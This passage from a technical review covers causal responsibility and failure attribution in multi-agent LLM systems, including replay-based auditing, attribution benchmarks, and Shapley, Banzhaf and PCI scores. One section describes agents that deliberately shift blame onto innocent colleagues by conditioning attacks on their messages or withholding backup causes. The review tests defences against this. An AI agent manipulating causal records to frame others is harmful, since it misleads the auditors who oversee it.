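The first assumption is the hardest to meet because exact replay requires the original model weights, random seeds and tool versions. Even with these, a server that handles several requests at once may add numbers in a different order and produce a different answer, so Du and Chen replay one run at a time on an otherwise idle server. An auditor usually can't control these conditions when another company hosts the model.

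For hosted models, *Audita* runs the original and changed versions n times each. It reports a cause only if the share of runs that end in the accident falls by at least

δ + 2√(ln(4/α) / 2n)

Here δ is the smallest reduction worth reporting, and α is the accepted chance of wrongly reporting a cause. With δ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the rule requires:

| Runs of each version | Fall needed to report a cause |
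|---|---|
| 10 | 104 percentage points, which is impossible |
| 20 | 76 points |
| 100 | 40 points |
| 500 | 23 points |

With 20 runs of each version, the auditor could confirm that removing both planners' proposals prevents an accident that otherwise always happens. Finding a message whose removal cuts the risk from 100% to 50% would take more runs. The rule is cautious because it works for any probabilities. A test designed for yes-or-no results would generally need fewer runs.

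Sharing random numbers between the two versions also helps. In *CascadeLedger*, Hu and colleagues found that routers without faults made different choices in 7.9% of paired runs when each run drew its own random numbers, but never when both runs in a pair shared them. If the host offers no control over randomness, the auditor can at least reuse the recorded reply to every call whose input hasn't changed, and make new calls only after the change takes effect.

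The host may have updated or withdrawn the model since the incident, so *Audita* reports the share of replayed actions that match the recorded ones. If that share is low in a replay with nothing changed, the system under test may no longer be the one that failed.

### When only the log survives

If nobody can rerun the system, the usual method is to give a language model the log and ask which agent and step caused the failure. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests this on 184 failed runs with human-checked labels. Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which the model names the right agent. Step accuracy is stricter because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, one agent may take many steps in a run.

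The best methods in the original Who&When study reached 53.5% agent accuracy and 14.2% step accuracy. Du and Chen tested its three ways of prompting a judge with Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024:

| Method | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the whole log at once | 41.3% | 25.5% |
| Judge reads one step at a time | 51.1% | 30.4% |
| Judge repeatedly narrows the log by half | 41.8% | 33.7% |
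| *Audita*, without replay or signatures | 40.8% | 32.1% |

Without replay, *Audita* does no better than the judges. Today's best models are probably more accurate than these figures suggest, but even a better model can't describe two sufficient causes by naming only one. *CoLFA* (2026), one of the newest methods, still chooses one decisive step and holds the agent that took it responsible.

Some of the low accuracy may be due to the benchmark. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several reasonable explanations, and that modern models agree with human experts when the scoring allows for this. This is a fair objection to counting every answer that differs from the benchmark's as an error. But it doesn't show that the judges can distinguish causes that jointly produced a failure from differing opinions about what caused it. That requires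 testing what would have happened if the agents had acted differently.

Newer benchmarks are larger but don't fill this gap. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro's creators built its 12,326 failures by injecting an error into a successful run and keeping the case only if the run then failed. Every injected error is therefore a but-for cause, because the run had succeeded without it. A method can score perfectly on these labels without recognising an overdetermined failure.

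Injected errors can also leave clues to their location. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that the agent's recorded reasoning stops at the injected error in one of the benchmark's eight text systems. A judge could use that gap to find the labelled step without working out what went wrong.

Judges also tend to blame someone even when nobody is responsible. Du and Chen simulated accidents caused entirely by outside events and told the judges they could answer "NONE", but the judges still named a culprit in every run. *Audita*, which could replay the incidents, named no culprit in any of 300 cases.

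### Report causes with their contingencies

For the two planners, the auditor should report that each proposal has a degree of 1/2, that each is the other's contingency set, and that removing both prevented the accident on replay. The report should also list the dispatcher and controller as relays. *Audita* also lists which duties each agent had and whether it broke them.

These duties account for much of *Audita*'s measured advantage. Du and Chen tested it on a team of agents solving school maths problems, with a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combines their answers, and a verifier. They injected faults that caused 145 failures. In 138 of these, both a solver that made an error and the aggregator were responsible, because the aggregator would have prevented the failure if it had performed its duty. They scored each method by how far its verdicts were from the correct ones, with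 0 for a perfect match. The last two columns come from the simulated facility.

| Method | Maths team | Two sufficient commands | Required halt never sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Audita*, with duties | 0.170 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| *Audita*, causes only | 0.408 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| One change at a time | 0.408 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 | 0.833 | 0.667 |
| Judge reading the whole log | 0.589 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

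On the maths team, *Audita* without duties scores exactly the same as changing one message at a time. One would expect this if nearly every cause there was a but-for cause, which is how Du and Chen describe the aggregators. When two commands are each sufficient for the outcome, searching for contingencies lowers the error from 1.000 to 0.667.

The comparison favours *Audita* because the correct verdicts depend on duties, which the other methods do not take into account. The perfect scores in the facility come from comparing *Audita* with a separate program that applies the same definitions. These scores are good evidence that the software works, but not that a court or an accident investigator would reach the same verdicts.

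Keeping causes and duties separate also protects innocent agents. Suppose an attacker sends a dangerous command if a colleague's harmless message arrives, citing that message as the reason, and otherwise behaves normally. Removing the colleague's message would have prevented the accident, so the colleague is a but-for cause, with a degree of responsibility of 1. Signatures don't clear the colleague, because every message is genuine.

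A second attack removes a backup cause. Suppose either of two vehicles' routes would have led to a collision on its own, and the attacker withholds one. The collision now depends on the other route, although the agent that produced it has done nothing different. If both routes count as components, the attacker has already made the change in that agent's contingency set, which raises the agent's degree of responsibility from 1/2 to 1.

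Du and Chen simulated 600 incidents with these attacks. The innocent agent's degree rose to 1 in all of them, but *Audita* never found that agent culpable, because the agent had broken no duty. This protection depends on how good the list of duties is. When they kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of conduct, the culpability finding changed in 69.8% of cases. An audit that assigns blame therefore has to state which standard it applied and who chose it.

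## Turning causes into degrees of responsibility

A degree of responsibility of 1/2 means that one other component would have had to change before this one made a difference. It is easily misread as half of the responsibility. In the invoice pipeline, the rule check (A), the reader (B) and the comparator (C) each have a degree of 1/2, for a total of 1.5. As Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic note in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), degrees need not sum to 1, so an auditor can't use them directly to divide a bill for damages.

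The degree also does not depend on how many contingency sets a component has. The rule check has two minimal sets and the reader has one, but both have a degree of 1/2. Urbaniak and colleagues mention that in 2016 Babak Salimi and others found such rankings unintuitive for database queries and replaced the degree with a measure of causal effect.

### Four scores for one invoice

Two older scores, from the theory of voting and cooperative games, do take account of the number of combinations. For the Shapley value, start with everything off and switch the components on one at a time, in every possible order. Each time, credit the component that first enables the pipeline to stop the invoice. The formatter (D) never does, so six orders are enough:

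| Order of switching on | Component credited |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | A |
| A, C, B | A |
| B, A, C | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, B, A | B |

The rule check gets 4/6, or 2/3, and the reader and the comparator get 1/6 each.

A component's Banzhaf value is the share of on-off combinations of the other components in which it decides the outcome. The rule check (A) decides the outcome in three of the four combinations of B and C, all except the one with both on. The reader (B) decides it in one combination of four, when A is off and C is on, and the comparator (C) also decides it in one of four, when A is off and B is on.

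*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) adds a measure called sufficient responsibility. A component's sufficient responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest group that contains it, is enough to produce the outcome and has no unnecessary member. The rule check is enough alone, so its value is 1, while the reader and the comparator are enough only together, so each has a value of 1/2.

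| Component | Degree of responsibility | Sufficient responsibility | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rule check | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| B, document reader | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| C, comparator | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| D, currency formatter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3/2 | 2 | 1 | 5/4 |

The degree of responsibility suits an auditor who wants to know how many other things would have to go wrong before a component became critical. Sufficient responsibility is more useful for simplifying a pipeline, since it shows how few parts would have given the same result. The Shapley value is the natural choice for dividing a fixed sum, such as the money the checks saved, because the shares add up to the whole.

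The Banzhaf value comes closest to predicting how often a component will matter, but it assumes that every other component is off half the time. An auditor can use real failure rates instead. If the other components each work 95% of the time, independently of one another, the rule check decides the outcome for 9.75% of such invoices (1 − 0.95²) and the reader for 4.75% (0.05 × 0.95).

### Ranking pixels, features and obstacles

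An image has far too many pixels for an exact search, so researchers estimate the degree and use it as a ranking. Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, treat a pixel as a component that they can mask with a background colour. Their tool, CET, works as follows:

1. Cut the image into four regions at random and classify it with each combination of regions masked, which takes 15 runs.
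2. Work out each region's degree of responsibility from these results.
3. Cut every region with a degree above zero into four again. Stop when the pieces are small or all four have the same degree.
4. Spread each piece's degree evenly over its pixels, and average the results from 50 random starting cuts.
5. Restore pixels to a blank image in order of rank until the classifier gives the original label. Those pixels are the explanation.

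Step 3 relies on important pixels lying in important regions, which seems safe for photographs of ordinary objects.

CET outperformed the other tools when something covered part of the object. The researchers pasted patches over photographs, and more than 60% of CET's explanations avoided the patch completely, almost 20% better than the next tool, RISE. But on unobstructed images with a known target, an older tool called DeepCover located the target in 76.7% of cases, compared with 72.3% for CET, 70.7% for Extremal and 55.8% for RISE.

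The 2026 successor, ReX, produces explanations that average 3% to 5% of the image, the smallest of any tested tool that doesn't look inside the classifier. They also overlap less with irrelevant parts of the image. ReX's stated aim is to rank pixels by sufficient responsibility, but its published ranking step still counts masked regions, as CET's does. If a label needs two regions together, counting masked regions gives each a score of 1, while sufficient responsibility gives each 1/2. ReX's heat maps therefore don't quite show sufficient responsibility, but its explanations are still sound because it runs the classifier to check that the final pixels are enough for the label.

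Many features can take more than two values, and the plain degree counts a feature as a cause even if only one rare value would change the outcome. The RESP score, which Leopoldo Bertossi and colleagues proposed in 2020, accounts for how likely the outcome is to change. With the changes in the smallest contingency set Γ in place, it averages over the feature's possible values to find how much the chance of the outcome falls, then divides that fall by 1 + |Γ|. For example, with the rule check off, three of the six replacement readings tried earlier led to payment. If those six were equally likely, the chance of a stop would fall from 1 to 1/2, and the reading's RESP score would be (1 − 1/2)/2 = 1/4.

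Another weakness of 1/(k + 1) is that it produces many ties. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, describe a simulated car that crashes on a track with ten obstacles. Removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented the crash, so all five have a degree of 1, although just three of them are enough to reproduce it. The researchers replace the number of changes with a distance, d, which measures how far the obstacles have to move:

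distance-weighted degree = 1/(1 + d)

The three obstacles that reproduce the crash then score 0.90, 0.66 and 0.55, and the other two score 0.38 and 0.36.

Yaacov and colleagues tested both rankings on 15 kinds of track with 10 to 14 obstacles, measuring how early each ranking covered the groups of obstacles that were enough to cause the crash. The distance-weighted ranking did better in 74 of the 75 combinations of track and obstacle count. Weighting by distance could also help with thresholds in a pipeline, where moving a threshold by 1% is a more plausible contingency than doubling it. But when settings have different units, someone has to decide, for example, how many seconds of delay equal one point of confidence, and that choice can change the ranking.

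### Averaging over contingencies

Suppose somebody drops a lit match beside a fuel pump and starts a fire. In another version, the match falls 200 feet away, sets light to a passing squirrel's tail, and the squirrel runs to the pump. Urbaniak and colleagues point out that a definition satisfied by a single suitable contingency gives the same verdict on both, although the second depends on a fluke. Their alternative, probabilistic causal impact (PCI), averages over contingencies and can give unlikely ones less weight. To score a variable X when the actual outcome was y\*:

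1. Draw a value for everything in the model that is random.
2. Draw a group of suspects that includes X, and a group of witnesses to hold at their actual values.
3. Run the model with the suspects at their actual values. The result is yˢ.
4. Run it again with the same random values and witnesses but different values for the suspects. The result is yⁿ.
5. Score the pair with a function ci, and average over many draws.

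PCI(X) = P(X is a suspect) × 𝔼[ci(yˢ, yⁿ, y\*)]

For a yes-or-no outcome, ci is 1 if yˢ equals y\* and yⁿ doesn't, and 0 otherwise. For a numeric outcome, ci can be |yⁿ − y\*| − |yˢ − y\*|.

The main comparison with SHAP uses a less predictable version of the biased bank. The bank now checks the credit of 20% of women and 90% of men, and rejects everyone it doesn't check. A man who fails the check still gets a loan 5% of the time. For a woman with bad credit, like Alice, the most common situation (70%) is that the bank doesn't check her but would have checked a man. In that situation, the draws that include her gender give these results:

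| What changes | Record of a failed check | Chance of a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Recomputed | 5% |
| Gender | Held at "none" | 100% |
| Gender and credit | Recomputed | 100% |
| Gender and credit | Held at "none" | 100% |

The second row comes from the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. It is what moves gender above credit in the final scores:

| Method | Alice's gender | Alice's credit |
|---|---|---|
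| SHAP (size of the score) | 0.107 | 0.174 |
| Average effect among similar people | 0.045 | 0.180 |
| PCI without witnesses | 0.210 | 0.240 |
| PCI with the failed-check record as a witness | 0.263 | 0.199 |

(The published PCI figures multiply by the 2/3 chance of being a suspect twice. Under the paper's own definition, the last row should be 0.394 and 0.298, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

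SHAP also gives gender the same weight, 0.107, for Alice and for Bob, a man whom the bank checked and refused for bad credit. PCI gives Alice's gender 0.263 and Bob's 0.019. The scores differ because SHAP explains how a prediction departs from the average prediction, while PCI starts from what happened to the particular applicant. This is an advantage in an audit, but PCI requires a full probabilistic model of the system. If that model is wrong, the scores will be wrong, with nothing to indicate the error.

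Credit's score of 0.199 is harder to defend. Urbaniak and colleagues justify a score above zero on the grounds that the bank may have checked Alice. But credit still scores 0.194 when the calculation includes only the situations in which the bank didn't check her. That score comes from draws that also change her gender, and in some of those, changing her gender alone would have been enough.

The invoice pipeline shows how far this can go. Suppose PCI draws groups of up to a certain size, with every size equally likely, and uses no witnesses:

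| Largest group | A | B and C, each | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

With groups of one component, PCI repeats the single ablations and finds nothing. With groups of up to four, the irrelevant formatter scores 0.38 because it is often grouped with components that matter. A PCI score above zero is therefore not evidence that a component was a cause. Urbaniak and colleagues prove that keeping only the minimal groups gives the same verdicts as the Halpern-Pearl definition, and they recommend checking whether the ranking changes with group size, so an auditor should do both.

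In tests on artificial models with known answers, PCI passed all ten checks of whether it ranked active, preempted and irrelevant causes correctly. It was right at least 85% of the time on models of up to about 60 variables, and ran within an hour on models of 73 to 145. Trying every subset timed out at about 17 variables, but that is the slowest exact method, and the solvers described earlier handle thousands of variables when the model consists of logical formulas. In an epidemic model where the but-for test couldn't separate a lockdown from mask-wearing, PCI gave the lockdown about twice the responsibility and ranked it first in 18 of 20 simulated epidemics. On a commercial property-valuation model, PCI spread responsibility more widely than SHAP did, but the correct attribution for that model is unknown.

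One argument for PCI doesn't hold up. In a standard puzzle, one enemy poisons a desert traveller's water and another empties his canteen. When the poison kills him, the poisoner's PCI score is 1/3. If the dose is fatal only 10% of the time, the score falls to 5/24, which Urbaniak and colleagues present as a proper discount for an unreliable method. But the calculation assumes that this dose was fatal, so it doesn't use the 10% figure. The score falls because the new model has one more variable that can serve as a witness, and it would fall just as far for a dose fatal 99% of the time.

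### Several decisions over time

When the same agent acts more than once, the original degree of responsibility can be lower for worse conduct. Triantafyllou and colleagues imagine an assassin who poisons a glass of water and would have poisoned it later if it had still been clean. Preventing the death requires changing two actions, so the assassin's degree is 1/2. An assassin who would have tried only once gets 1. In a pipeline, an agent that keeps retrying a bad payment would likewise score lower than one that tries only once.

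Their remedy is to leave an agent's own actions out of the contingency when computing that agent's score. For a cause with |X| actions and a contingency with |W|, the score is

m / (|X| + |W| − w)

where m is the number of the agent's actions in the cause and w is the number in the contingency. Both assassins now get 1. The agent's overall degree is a weighted average of this score over all the causes found, so the number of causes matters as well.

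The choice of weights can reverse the result. In one of the paper's examples, two partners play a card game against another pair, and the game ends in a draw. A search finds nine distinct causes of their failure to win. Counting different alternative moves and contingencies separately gives 19 entries. Applying the formulas to that list gives:

| How the causes count | Partner 0 | Partner 1 |
|---|---|---|
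| Original degree, best single entry | 1 | 0.50 |
| Average over the nine causes | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Average over all 19 entries | 0.32 | 0.61 |

Partner 0 could have won the game for the pair by changing one move. Partner 1 would have needed a second change, but had many more changes to choose from. Anyone who names the more responsible partner therefore has to explain why they gave the number of changes needed and the number of options available the weights they did.

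Triantafyllou and colleagues also change the definition of a cause. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who is watching poisons the wine instead. The bodyguard couldn't have saved the victim, because the assassin would have poisoned the water if the antidote had been in the wine. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition still counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death, because it allows the poison to be held fixed in the wine, where the antidote would have worked. Triantafyllou and colleagues instead start from a minimal set of actions that, if changed, would have prevented the outcome with nothing else held fixed. They then count an action as part of the cause only if the agent would still have had the same information when taking it. The other actions in the set become the contingency.

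The definitions were compared on 250 card games that the partners failed to win. In at least half of the six-card games, the modified definition counted as causes two or more of the partners' 12 moves that the new definition treats as contingencies. Correcting such disagreements changed the partners' degrees of responsibility by a combined 50% to 112% in the most extreme games, depending on the scoring rule. These experiments assume that the auditor knows every agent's strategy and all the random draws, but an auditor of language-model agents rarely does.

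### Blame

Responsibility depends on what happened, and blame also depends on what the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the average degree of responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely the agent thought each one was.

Suppose a manager retires the rule check, the comparator turns out to have been off too, and the company pays a faulty invoice. The retirement is a but-for cause of the payment, with a degree of responsibility of 1. If the manager had believed there was a 95% chance that the rest of the pipeline was working and a 5% chance that the comparator was off, the degree of blame is

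0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05

because with a working comparator, the retirement would not have led to a payment. A manager who knew that the comparator was off has a degree of blame of 1 for the same decision.

This makes ignorance an excuse, even when the manager could have found out by reading a dashboard. The auditor can instead use the beliefs a careful manager would have had, but then needs a standard of care, much as *Audita* needs a list of duties. Blame in this sense doesn't apply to a rule check or an attention head, because neither has beliefs to average over. For a language-model agent, the auditor can reasonably start from the messages the agent had received, though turning them into probabilities takes judgement.

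### How people assign responsibility

The formula 1/(k + 1) is a convention, but it can be compared with people's judgements. Urbaniak and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado in which each participant played repeated rounds of a game with three computer players. All four counted triangles in complicated diagrams, and the participant then assigned responsibility for the group's result to each player. The game had three versions, each with a different rule for combining the four answers. Participants' judgements changed with the rule, and Chockler and Halpern's account predicted them better than the rival models.

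That supports the general idea that a person seems less responsible when more would have had to change. It doesn't show that people's judgements fall in the exact proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, since a model can fit the data better than its rivals without fitting it closely.

In later experiments, reported in 2012, Ro'i Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado found that people also respond systematically to the number of ways a team member could have become decisive, which the degree ignores. In the invoice pipeline, people would therefore probably give the rule check more credit than the reader, as the Shapley and Banzhaf values do. An auditor who reports 1/2 for both should list the contingency sets alongside the degrees to show this difference.
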